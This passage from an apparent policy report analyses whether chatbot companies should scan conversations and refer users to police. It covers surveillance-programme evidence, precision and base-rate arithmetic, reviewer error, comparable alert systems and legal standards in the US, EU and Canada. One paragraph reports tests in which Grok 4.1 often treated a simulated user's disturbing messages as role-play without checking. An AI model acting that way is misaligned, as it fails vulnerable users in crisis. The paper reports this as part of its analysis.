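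The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviewed the NSA's phone records program in January 2014. Its chairman, David Medine, described the board as an independent agency that ensures counterterrorism is balanced with privacy and civil liberties (*Statement of David Medine*, 2014). After classified briefings, the board could not identify "a single instance" in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *A watchdog agency couldn’t find one instance where NSA phone spying*.

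A review group appointed by President Barack Obama had similarly found in December 2013 that information from the programme was not essential to preventing attacks, and that investigators could readily have obtained it in time through conventional court orders.

This finding complicates the case for link-based search. Following links from a suspect may work well, but an agency can ask a phone company for that suspect's records without collecting everyone else's. The bulk programme could add value only where a specific request would have been too slow or too narrow, and the reviewers found hardly any such cases.

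Congress replaced the programme in 2015. Under the USA Freedom Act, phone companies kept the records, and the NSA requested those of a suspect's contacts and of the contacts' own contacts. According to FCW, this narrower search still produced more than 434 million call records from 11 targets in 2018, or about 39 million per target, though some were duplicates.

The PCLOB reported in 2020 that the successor cost over $100 million in three years and repeatedly collected faulty data despite the NSA's efforts to fix the problem. It led to only 15 intelligence reports, at nearly $7 million each. The board found that the FBI received information it did not already have in only two instances, and attributed the low yield partly to changes in technology since the original programme. By the time the board finished its review, the NSA had suspended collection and taken the equipment out of service,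 according to *Statement of Chairman Adam Klein*.

The programme probably never stopped a massacre, since the government itself acknowledged its limited relative value and the agency would have had every reason to tell its overseers about such a success. A single report that stopped one could in principle have justified the $100 million.

### Section 702 and the limits of outside judgement

The same board judged another programme much more favourably. In July 2014 it found that collection under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had value for counterterrorism. Section 702 lets the government collect the contents of calls and emails when it reasonably believes that the target is a foreigner outside the United States, as barnoldlaw explains.

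The two findings are more convincing together because the board criticised one programme and approved the other, which it would not have done if it had opposed all surveillance or simply trusted the agencies.

Unlike the bulk collection of phone records, Section 702 starts from chosen targets and collects what people say as well as whom they call. Either difference could explain its success, so that success doesn't show that search works whenever it has specific targets. Stellar Wind's wiretaps also had targets and content, yet the FBI apparently found no significant tips in its second study. That study counted only results in the United States, so it would have missed much of what an agency learns about terrorists abroad.

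Officials' accounts of their successes are hard to assess. When the inspectors general asked about Stellar Wind, people at different agencies tended to cite the same few cases, and the declassified report blacks out its discussion of them. The NSA's part of the report describes one success as the programme's most important because it probably saved more lives than any other. The released text does not identify that success, so readers can't confirm or rule out the claim.

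Some secrecy is reasonable, since explaining how a plot was found shows future plotters what to avoid. But secrecy also shields weak programmes from scrutiny. POGO's *Testimony in Support of Increased Transparency and Reform of FISA Surveillance* criticises the NSA for repeatedly insisting that its call-records programme was valuable while refusing to say whether it had helped to discover or disrupt any threat. The findings of reviewers with access to classified material therefore deserve more weight than officials' claims or outsiders' guesses.

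### From phone records to chat logs

Chat logs can contain stated intentions, which SKYNET's phone records could not. The National Research Council considered intent much more subjective to judge than capability, because analysts usually have to infer it from people's associations or from what they read and search for online. Analysts have much less to guess when a user describes his plan.

Many chatbot users who later become violent will not describe a plan. The Florida State University suspect's early questions about terrorists resemble the online searches the council had in mind. The council warned that suspecting people for their "intellectual explorations" leads towards thought crime. For a user who only asks questions, a chat log may be little more useful than a search history.

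Chatbot companies are also poorly placed to search by links. Phone records show who called whom, but chatbot users talk to software, so there are usually no contacts to follow. Companies therefore mostly have to rely on pattern-based search, which has no publicly confirmed success among the programmes described here.

One useful exception is that when a company bans a user for violence, it can search for other accounts linked by the same phone number, payment card or device. Banned users are a small group, and dangerous people are probably much more common among them than among users in general, so this search has a favourable base rate. OpenAI had a system for finding returning users, but it didn't find the Tumbler Ridge user's second account before the attack. Improving that system might do more good than making the general classifier slightly more accurate.

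The police can follow links too. If they already have good reason to fear that someone is planning an attack, they could ask a court for that person's conversations, without any company scanning everyone else's. This would miss a planner whom nobody suspects.

An AI company would face much the same shortage of training cases as the NSA did in Pakistan. If it knew of seven attackers among its users, it might be tempted to add everyone its reviewers had referred to the police to the training data, just as the NSA added phones from reports about couriers. Verhelst and colleagues warn that people on US watch lists would make poor training examples because the lists contain so many errors. Software trained on past referrals would likewise learn to find users whom reviewers consider dangerous, including those they misjudged. Its flags would match the reviewers' judgments more often, which the company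 could easily mistake for finding more attackers.

Companies can easily avoid one of Stellar Wind's problems by recording what each referral leads to. Mueller thought it very difficult to measure a programme's effectiveness without "tagging" its leads so that their contributions can be traced later. OpenAI could number every referral and ask the police to quote the number when they report the outcome. Rebuilding such records years later is much harder, as the CIA's inspector general found.

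Investigators' time is still limited, though for now this affects companies more than the police. At its recent pace, OpenAI makes about 800 referrals a year. If they were only as productive as the Stellar Wind tips in the FBI's first study, about ten a year would lead to something significant, and police forces around the world could probably handle the rest. If six companies each sent ten times as many, the police would receive 48,000 a year. A force that followed Mueller's rule would have to check every referral it received, so the companies' referral criteria would largely determine how its officers spent their time.

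## What human review adds, and what similar alert systems show

The employees who read the flags first largely determine how many harmless people those officers visit. In the worked example, the software flags 900 planners and about a million harmless users. Suppose reviewers read every case and keep 80% of the planners and 0.1% of the harmless users. That leaves 720 planners and about 1,000 harmless users, so precision rises from 0.09% to about 42%.

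In odds form, the reviewers have a likelihood ratio of 800 (80% divided by 0.1%). Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999,999 by the software's 900 and then by the reviewers' 800 gives odds of about 0.72 to 1, which is the same 42%. A single detector would need a likelihood ratio of 720,000 to match that. However, adding human review lowers the share of planners found from 90% to 72%.

The result depends heavily on reviewers wrongly keeping only 0.1% of the harmless users. If the text that misled the software also misleads the reviewers, they might wrongly keep 5%. They would then pass on 50,000 harmless people along with the 720 planners, and precision would be about 1.4%.

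### Independent errors

The exact rule for two stages is:

odds after review = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the software × likelihood ratio of the reviewers on flagged cases

A company therefore has to measure its reviewers on flagged cases. If it tests them on randomly chosen conversations, they will do very well, because most of those conversations are obviously harmless. Multiplying the likelihood ratio from that test by the software's is correct only if the two sets of errors are **independent given the truth**. This means that reviewers must be no more likely to misjudge harmless users the software flagged than those it didn't, and must recognise planners equally well whether or not the software flagged them.

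The condition for harmless users almost certainly fails. The software flags people because they write like planners, so reviewers see many harmless conversations that resemble real planning. Suppose 95% of the million false flags are obvious mistakes, such as song lyrics, and reviewers wrongly keep one in 1,000 of them. The other 5% would worry anybody, and reviewers keep half of those. That leaves 950 obvious mistakes and 25,000 worrying cases, and precision is about 2.7%. Teaching reviewers to recognise more song lyrics would barely raise it.

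Adding a second reader may not help much either. Suppose each reader keeps 80% of planners and 5% of harmless users, and a case goes forward only if both keep it. If their errors were independent, 576 planners and 2,500 harmless users would remain, a precision of about 19%. But two people with the same training who read the same transcript will often make the same mistake. If the second reader kept 95% of the planners and 80% of the harmless users the first had kept, precision would rise only from 1.4% after one reader to about 1.7% after two. High agreement among reviewers may therefore mean that a second opinion adds little.

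A second review helps most when it adds new evidence. Detectives could compare what Darren Zhou told ChatGPT with the messages on his ex-girlfriend's phone. OpenAI's reviewers can't do that, but they can read a user's earlier conversations, which the software may not have considered together.

Some evidence suggests that context helps language models too. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes tests by Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, in which a simulated user became increasingly delusional. Two of the five chatbots he tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, recognised the crisis better when they had more of the conversation. Grok 4.1 often treated disturbing messages as role-play and never checked whether they were. Nicholls was testing the chatbots' replies, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tested.

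### The reviewers' workload

At ten minutes a case, reading the 1,000,900 flags in the example would take about 167,000 hours, or about 83 person-years at roughly 2,000 working hours a year. A large AI company could easily afford that. Having two people read every case would double the time. Even with one reader per case, software with a false positive rate of 1% instead of 0.1% would raise the total above 800 person-years.

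Ten minutes isn't long, though. The Florida State University suspect had more than 270 conversations in a year, and one conversation in the study of delusional users contained 5,067 messages. A hurried reviewer will probably rely on passages the software has highlighted or a summary it has written. That makes the two stages less independent, because the reviewer is checking the software's flag against evidence the software selected.

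If the company employs only 20 reviewers, they can read 240,000 cases a year, or 24% of the total. Choosing cases at random, they would reach 216 of the 900 flagged planners and refer 173. Precision, the share of referrals that are correct, would still be 42%, so a company that tracked only precision would not notice that the process now finds only 17% of all planners.

Sorting the queue by score would help if the software ranks people planning violence near the top. Taking cases in order of arrival would be worse than picking at random, because the wait would keep growing and reviewers could reach a warning only after the planned date of the attack.

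OpenAI seems to have had too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. A woman it calls Sarah, who used to do this kind of work, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living.

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that "a small team" reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others. It has also announced plans for fully automated detection, in which only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, may reach human reviewers. The plans include encryption meant to keep messages inaccessible even to OpenAI. This would be good for privacy, but reviewers might then see only what the software passed on and have little chance to notice what it missed.

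OpenAI published its process in April 2026 without giving the size of its safety team or the share of flags the team dismisses. The hundreds of contractors Cox wrote about read chats to improve ChatGPT's answers, so they don't add to the safety team's capacity.

The number of referrals provides a rough check on the example. At its recent pace, OpenAI refers about 800 users a year, while reviewers in the example who wrongly kept 5% of harmless users would refer more than 50,000. So either OpenAI's process is much stricter or its software flags far fewer than a million people. Neither possibility is much evidence about precision, since a company could refer only 800 people and still be wrong about most of them.

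Reviewing every suicidal conversation would require far more people. It would take about 7,500 full-time employees to spend ten minutes on each of the estimated 1.8 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning each week.

The trusted-contact feature avoids most of this work because it applies only to users who have chosen a contact. If the software detects a risk, ChatGPT first encourages the user to get in touch with that person. OpenAI's staff then review the conversation, and the contact receives a message only if the staff also see a risk, according to Connecticut Public (2026).

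### How reliable reviewers are

OpenAI has not published error rates for its reviewers. Its employees disagreed about the Tumbler Ridge user, and researchers who label violent or suicidal messages also disagree fairly often. Even members of OpenAI's council on wellbeing do not know how the company estimated the number of users with signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Pulitzer Center. The best evidence on how people handle automated alerts comes from other fields.

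One danger is **automation bias**, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% when the suggestion was right to about 20% when it was wrong, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. A reviewer who opens a conversation because software has marked it as violent may be similarly inclined to see violence in it.

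People don't always defer to software, however. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score when they decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and the family's records. This fits the point about new evidence, since the radiologists had little information besides the image and the suggestion.

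Reviewers may also miss real cases because they see so few. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the worked example, about one flagged case in 1,100 is real. A reviewer who read 12,000 cases a year would see a real case less than once a month, and after dismissing a thousand cases in a row would probably be quick to dismiss the next. Reading a transcript is a different task from searching a picture, so the size of the effect on reviewers is uncertain.

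Airports keep security staff alert by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans they check. A chatbot company could do the same for its reviewers by adding the conversations of known attackers to their queue, with names and well-known details changed. This would also let the company measure the reviewers' recall, which is otherwise very hard to do.

### Alert systems with published results

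Some older alert systems are better documented publicly than any chatbot company's. Each row in the next table uses a different definition of a correct alert, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

| System | Volume | Correct alerts | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaggle in schools in Lawrence, Kansas | More than 1,200 alerts in 10 months | Just over a third | School officials saw a real issue |
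| Gaggle in schools in Polk County, Florida | Nearly 500 alerts in four years | About 14% | The alert led to involuntary hospitalisation |
| Reports of child abuse material to Irish police, 2020 | 4,192 reports | About 20% | The files showed child abuse |
| Reports of child abuse material to German federal police, 2024 | About 206,000 reports | About half | The content could be a crime under German law |
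| Models that predict suicide | 64 models, 14 million people | 1% or less in most models | The person died by suicide |

### School monitoring

The American company Gaggle makes software that monitors what students type on school devices, at school or at home, a Seattle Times reporter told KNKX (2025). About 1,500 school districts use it, according to EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes it. The Associated Press and The Seattle Times reported that Gaggle employees review what the algorithm flags before the company alerts a school. A person has therefore already reviewed the alerts that schools receive, much like a chatbot company's referrals.

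That makes the results from Lawrence discouraging. An Associated Press analysis, carried by Fortune (2025) in August, found that officials had judged almost two-thirds of the alerts to be nonissues. Homework triggered more than 200 of the false alarms. The Associated Press got the data through a public records request because companies like Gaggle don't disclose their rates of false alerts.

A precision of about a third is far higher than any in the worked example before review. But Gaggle looks for many things besides violence, including self-harm, bullying and nudity, and most of these are much more common than planned attacks. Officials in Lawrence called in students from a photography class because the software had flagged their pictures as nudity, though the students said none of the pictures showed any. According to Inquirer, the software had already deleted the pictures from the students'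 accounts, which made the mistake harder to prove.

In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in one year, about 10% of the district's enrolment, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. In the schools that Cornell and colleagues studied, staff treated about one threat per 310 pupils as serious each year. At that rate, Vancouver's roughly 22,000 students would make about 70 serious threats a year. Even if each threat came from a different student and Gaggle caught them all, only about 3% of the flagged students would have made a serious threat.

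School staff often see some value in the false alarms. A counsellor at one school said that alerts gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know, which is a fair point if the alert leads only to a friendly conversation. A student at another school, who was flagged for a short story with a mildly violent scene, called the monitoring "a bit much" but was glad the school was being careful. Some alerts also reveal serious trouble other than violence by the student. One student had asked a search engine why her boyfriend hit her, according to an earlier investigation that Fortune (2025) carried in March.

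Other mistakes do much more damage. Police arrested a 13-year-old girl after she made an offensive joke in an online chat with classmates, according to Morning Sun's *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*. WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025) reports that alerts in Polk County led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations under Florida's Baker Act. The table counts all 72 as correct, though some of those students may not have needed to go to hospital. Sam Boyd, a lawyer with the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember Baker Act examinations as traumatic and unhelpful.

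The alerts also create a collection of very private documents. The Vancouver district accidentally sent reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents in response to a request for records about the software, according to The Hechinger Report.

Gaggle has claimed that it saved 5,790 student lives between 2018 and 2023, or roughly 1,000 a year. EFF objects that the company designed the measure itself. The number is also implausibly high. Around 2,800 Americans aged 10 to 19 died by suicide in 2021, out of about 43 million. Gaggle's software covers about 6 million students, and at that rate about 400 of them would die by suicide each year, less than half the number Gaggle says it saves. The company presumably counts many students as saved who would not have died.

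Of the similar alert systems, Gaggle scans the material most like chatbot conversations, including diaries, stories and angry messages. But schools can check false alarms much more easily than a chatbot company can. A teacher can find out the same day whether a violent story was homework, and a counsellor who knows the student can ask what a message meant. If two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts are nonissues after review, a company that knows its users only through text shouldn't expect its reviewers to do better without evidence that they do.

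### Reports of child abuse material

AI companies report far more users for child abuse material than for planned violence. OpenAI made 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American nonprofit that collects such reports from technology companies and passes them to the police. That is about 300 times the pace of OpenAI's recent referrals for violence. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024.

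US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material they become aware of and can punish them for failing to. Like the lawsuits over missed attacks, this encourages companies to report when in doubt, and the police then have to sort through those reports.

Irish police could use only a minority of the reports they received in 2020, according to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. Of 4,192 reports, 852 contained child abuse material and 471 were false positives. The other two-thirds fell into neither group. A report can therefore be of little use without being plainly wrong, for example because it contains too little information. Germany's federal police found that about half the reports they received in 2024 did not concern a crime under German law.

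*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect on American police, who told the researchers that they could not easily tell which reports deserved attention first. Two reports might look similar, yet one could lead to a man who was abusing a child and the other to someone who had shared a tasteless meme. Estimates the researchers gathered suggest that 5% to 8% of US reports lead to an arrest. This is a poor measure of precision because even a correct flag may not lead to an arrest if police lack the time or information to pursue the offender.

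Human review by the company can also save the police time. If nobody at the company has looked at a file, American police may need a warrant to open it. A violence referral that a reviewer has read and explained should be easier to act on than an automatic report, if the explanation includes enough context.

Hill's 2022 New York Times report, *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor*, shows how a reviewer can repeat the software's mistake. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the images, and they looked like abuse to the reviewers too. Google closed his account and reported him. The police got the contents of the account through a search warrant, which let them establish what he was doing and clear him. Google still refused to restore the account, and it defended its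 reviewers' judgement.

Chatbot companies will probably make more of these mistakes when they look for violence, because a transcript is usually weaker evidence of a crime than an abuse image is. But OpenAI makes so few violence referrals that it could investigate each one far more carefully than anyone could investigate millions of images. If the law required companies to report threats and penalized those that didn't, they could easily end up making too many referrals to investigate each one that carefully.

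### Predicting suicide

Suicide researchers have published far more about the accuracy of their predictions than chatbot companies or Gaggle have. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski, Pruitt and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 17 studies with 64 models, most of which drew on medical records. Most models ranked people well, with an AUC of at least 0.80. But for most models, no more than 1% of the predicted suicides occurred.

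These results, from data on 14 million people, show the gap between AUC and precision expected from the arithmetic. Predicting suicide is also easier than finding attackers. About 14 Americans in 100,000 die by suicide each year, 140 times the assumed rate of planners in the worked example. At that base rate, a precision of 1% implies a likelihood ratio of about 70. With the same ratio, software looking for planners at one in a million would have a precision of about 0.007%. Many of the suicide models covered patients at higher risk than the general population, so their likelihood ratios were probably lower than 70.

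Predictions of suicide attempts are right more often than predictions of suicide deaths. Simon, Johnson, Lawrence and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits Using Electronic Health Records*, ranked visits to mental health clinics by risk. Within 90 days of visits in the top 5%, 5.4% of patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide. That group accounted for nearly half of all suicide deaths in the 90 days after such visits. A list can therefore include many of the people who will die by suicide in that period even if about 99.7% of the people on it will not.

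Medical records contain diagnoses, prescriptions and past attempts, but usually not what patients write in private. Chat logs may be better evidence of what someone currently intends. Facebook's suicide-prevention system was closer to chatbot scanning because it scanned posts and live videos. Software picked out worrying posts, trained staff read them, and in urgent cases the company contacted the emergency services. Facebook announced in 2018 that it had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. It did not publish how many of them had been in danger, so the figure has the same weakness as OpenAI's count of referrals.

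The US Department of Veterans Affairs has published much better evidence on what happens after an alert. Every month its software lists the 0.1% of patients at highest risk of suicide at each medical centre. A coordinator then asks a clinician to review each patient's care and contact the patient. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment Suicide Risk Modeling Clinical Program* (McCarthy, Cooper, Dent and colleagues, 2021) compared these patients with similar ones outside the programme. Those in the programme attended more appointments, were more likely to have a new safety plan, and had fewer recorded suicide attempts. The study did not establish that fewer of them died.

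Almost none of the patients on the list would have killed themselves that month, yet the programme seems to have done some good. A phone call from a clinic that already treats them costs little and may help even those who were never going to attempt suicide. The clinician can also gather new evidence by asking how the patient is. OpenAI has no clinician to make such a call, and when it contacts someone about violence, it usually contacts the police.

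## What precision a company or a state would need

How often a flag has to be right depends on what the company does about it. A police visit to a harmless person can do a lot of harm, while an unneeded phone call from a clinic does hardly any.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the precision of a group of flags, b the net benefit of acting on a real case, and c the harm of acting on a harmless person. The average gain from acting on one flagged person is:

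p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive when p × b is greater than c − p × c. Moving both p terms to the same side gives the break-even rule:

act if p > c / (b + c)

Pauker, who recommended the odds form of Bayes' rule to medical researchers, had derived the same threshold with Jerome Kassirer in 1975. They wanted to help doctors decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis was uncertain.

The precision a company needs depends only on the ratio between the benefit of acting on a real case and the harm of acting on a harmless person. If the benefit is 1,000 times the harm, a precision of about 0.1% is enough. If the two are equal, the company needs 50%. If the harm is ten times the benefit, as in the legal saying that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer, it needs about 91%.

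By the same rule, a company that acts at precision p behaves as if b were at least (1 − p) / p times c. In the worked example, where precision is 0.09%, referring everyone the software flags makes sense only to someone who thinks a correct referral does at least 1,100 times as much good as a wrong one does harm.

Pollanen proposes a similar figure for courts, the "number needed to detain", which is 1 divided by the precision. At a precision of 12%, a court would jail about eight defendants to prevent one violent offence. A judge may find this number easier to weigh than a label such as "high risk".

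### Thresholds for six actions

The next table applies the rule to people planning violence. One unit is the harm a harmless user suffers when an employee reads a flagged conversation. All the values are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

| Action | Harm to a harmless person (c) | Net benefit for a planner (b) | Break-even precision (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reply from the chatbot | 0.1 | 500 | 0.02% |
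| Human review | 2 | 8,000 | 0.025% |
| Account ban | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Welfare check | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Police referral | 1,000 | 10,000 | 9.1% |
| Arrest | 20,000 | 20,000 | 50% |

Human review prevents violence only through the referrals that follow. If reviewers keep 80% of planners, the benefit per planner is 80% of 10,000 units, or 8,000. Being read does a harmless user 1 unit of harm, and a wrongful referral does 1,000. If reviewers wrongly keep 0.1% of harmless users and the company refers everyone they keep, the expected harm is 2 units per harmless user. If they wrongly keep 5%, the harm rises to 51 units, almost all of it from wrongful referrals, and the break-even precision rises to 0.63%. That is about seven times the precision of the software, so reviewing the flags would do more harm than good.

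A ban needs higher precision than a welfare check because someone planning violence can go elsewhere after being banned. However, if a company bans people just for breaking its rules, precision should be far higher for rule-breaking than for planned violence.

A company choosing between a referral and a welfare check should compare how much more harm and good the referral does. A referral does 900 units more harm than a welfare check when the flag is wrong and 5,000 units more good when it is right, so it is better only if precision is above about 15%. Between 2% and 15%, the welfare check is better. In many places the police also carry out welfare checks, so the company should tell them which one it is requesting.

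Here is how the thresholds compare with the precision at each stage of the worked example:

| Stage | Precision | Actions that pay at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 0.0001% | None |
| Flagged by the software | 0.09% | Cautious reply; human review, if reviewers are accurate |
| Kept by reviewers who wrongly keep 5% of harmless users | 1.4% | Cautious reply |
| Kept by reviewers who struggle only with worrying cases | 2.7% | Cautious reply, welfare check |
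| Kept by reviewers who wrongly keep 0.1% of harmless users | 42% | Everything except arrest |

People's values affect the decision most in the middle of this table. Someone who thinks a correct referral does 100,000 units of good would need a precision of only about 1%, and would accept referrals from the reviewers who wrongly keep 5%. At a precision of 42%, people with very different values would agree that referrals do more good than harm. Someone would object only if they thought a wrong referral did at least 72% as much harm as a correct one does good. At 0.09%, nearly everyone should object. Measuring the reviewers' accuracy would therefore settle more of the dispute than further argument about what a life or a private conversation is worth.

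### What the rule leaves out

A company has to apply the threshold to the weakest cases it refers, because overall precision can be high even when some referrals are bad. If it refers 100 users who each have a 60% chance of being planners and another 100 who each have a 2% chance, its overall precision is 31%, well above the 9.1% it needs, but it still shouldn't have referred the second group.

Every referral also uses police time, whether or not it is right. If handling each one keeps officers from other work worth k units, the threshold rises to (c + k) / (b + c). With k at 500, referrals need a precision of about 14% instead of 9.1%. The value of k probably grows with the number of referrals, because an officer can fit in one extra case a month but not twenty.

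The police may also fail to stop an attack. The 10,000 units in the table could represent an attack worth 20,000 units that the police stop half the time. If they stop only one in ten, b falls to 2,000 and the required precision rises to 33%. The police already knew the Tumbler Ridge user, so assuming they stop half may be optimistic. A clumsy visit could provoke someone. If acting on real planners does more harm than good on average, no level of precision can justify it.

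The rule counts only people whom the company acts on, so it leaves out the chilling effect on everyone else. With accurate reviewers, the 720 correct referrals in the worked example do 7.2 million units of good. The 1,000 or so wrong referrals do a million units of harm in total, and the million or so needless readings do another million, which leaves a net gain of 5.2 million. If monitoring leads a million harmless users to stop confiding in the chatbot, as in the earlier estimate, it does more harm than good once they lose more than 5.2 units each on average, which is about the harm of having five conversations read.

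Many people also reject the trade itself, because they think a harmless man's right not to be arrested does not shrink as the feared attack gets worse. But if a correct arrest did 200,000 units of good, the rule would allow arrests at a precision of about 9%, which means arresting ten harmless people for each planner. Livermore and colleagues saw the same problem in confining people because they might kill. Treating b and c as numbers is reasonable for choosing a chatbot's reply or deciding whether to read a conversation, but it is a poor way to decide whom to lock up.

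### Standards of evidence in US law

The law requires more evidence for more serious actions, though it rarely sets a numerical threshold. The next table lists the main standards, including two from outside the United States.

| Standard | Evidence needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US emergency disclosure | Good-faith belief in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | A company may tell the government |
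| Reasonable suspicion (US) | Specific facts that suggest a crime | Police may briefly stop someone |
| Probable cause (US) | A fair probability of a crime, or of finding evidence | Police may arrest someone or get a search warrant |
| Article 18 of the EU Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | A hosting company must tell the authorities |
| Canada's Bill C-34 (not yet law) | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious bodily harm | A regulator must advise companies when to tell the police |

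The US Stored Communications Act limits when providers may hand over customers' messages. According to the text on FindLaw, a provider may disclose them to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that an emergency requires disclosure "without delay". The rule sets no minimum probability, so a company could comply even if nine out of ten of its good-faith disclosures turned out to be wrong.

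The Act also lets a provider give the police messages that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A company that scans every conversation for violence would have difficulty arguing that it obtained such messages inadvertently, so it probably has to rely on the emergency rule.

The Act may not cover chatbots, and Cheon and colleagues leave the question open. In a paper described by Stanford CIS (2026), Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell argue from the Act's legislative history that it covers prompts to an AI service. If they are wrong, a company's own privacy policy may be one of the few limits on what it can voluntarily disclose.

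Good faith isn't enough for police officers, who need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to arrest them. Courts have refused to turn either standard into a percentage, but C. M. A. McCauliff asked federal judges to do so in a survey published in 1982. The judges' answers averaged roughly 30% for reasonable suspicion and 45% for probable cause. By those figures, the 42% in the worked example would be enough for a brief stop but not quite enough for an arrest.

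A statistic about a group is rarely enough on its own, though, because officers need facts about the individual. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man at a bus stop was carrying a gun. He was, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the call alone did not justify searching him. A referral from OpenAI is much better evidence of what somebody wrote than an anonymous call would be, but it may offer little more evidence of whether the writer meant it.

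Probable cause also depends on the crime. A transcript may be enough to arrest someone for making written threats, whether or not he meant them. In the earlier example of 200 referrals, 60% of the users had made a criminal threat and 10% were planning violence. Lawful arrests can therefore be common among referred users even when few of them are dangerous.

Pollanen compares a precision of 50%, only as an analogy, with the standard in ordinary civil cases, where a claim has to be more likely true than not. He notes that the Supreme Court considered higher standards of proof for committing people to psychiatric hospitals, and that lawyers have never agreed on what chance of a future crime justifies jailing a defendant before trial. They will probably be slow to agree on the precision needed for referrals, too.

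### Duties to notify in Europe and Canada

In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have happened, are happening or are likely to happen. The threat need not be imminent, so the duty is broader than OpenAI's criteria for a referral.

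Article 18 applies to services that store information at a user's request. It is debatable whether this includes private chatbot conversations, since the law's drafters mainly had websites and social media in mind. The Act also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users. Because a company has to report what it notices but does not have to look, a cautious company has some reason to look less.

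Canada may advise companies to report dangerous users to the police without requiring them to do so. The Government of Canada introduced *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* on 10 June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge attack. The text published by the Parliament of Canada contains no duty to report such users. Under section 17, a new Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and what information it should send.

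Those guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. Canadian courts treat reasonable suspicion as a matter of possibility, not probability, and the bill requires only suspicion of a risk. Referrals with a precision of a few per cent, below the illustrative 9.1%, could therefore meet that wording. The Commission could recommend referrals in narrower circumstances, and it would have to consider privacy and freedom of expression.

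Section 51 would impose a different duty. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. This resembles the cautious reply in the table, which needs very little precision. But breaking off the conversation does more harm than a gentle reply if the user is a frightened person who has finally managed to talk about these thoughts.

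Companies that break the rules would face administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of their global revenue, whichever is greater, according to DLA Piper (2026). For the most serious offences, fines could reach $20 million or 5%.

By 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony on the bill left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass in some form. But a Conservative MP quoted in Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) cited the government's estimate that it would take 12 to 18 months or more to set up the regulator and issue rules or guidance. Companies may have to wait until 2028 for guidelines on referrals.

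British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the federal online safety bill but thought it fell short, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she asked for Criminal Code changes that would hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and Bill C-34 would give police and prosecutors adequate tools.

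The province and the local school board have also sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under California law over the decision not to tell the police. Sharma notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* (2026) that no court has applied the duty at the centre of the case to an AI company. A ruling for the province could create a duty to warn before any legislature has decided what evidence should trigger it.

### When a company's search counts as the state's

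In the United States, making scanning compulsory to get more attackers reported could instead bring the scanning under the limits of the Fourth Amendment. The amendment limits searches by the government, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, so a company that scans conversations for its own reasons needs no warrant. If the government compels the search, or encourages it strongly enough, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, an issue lawyers call the **state-action** question.

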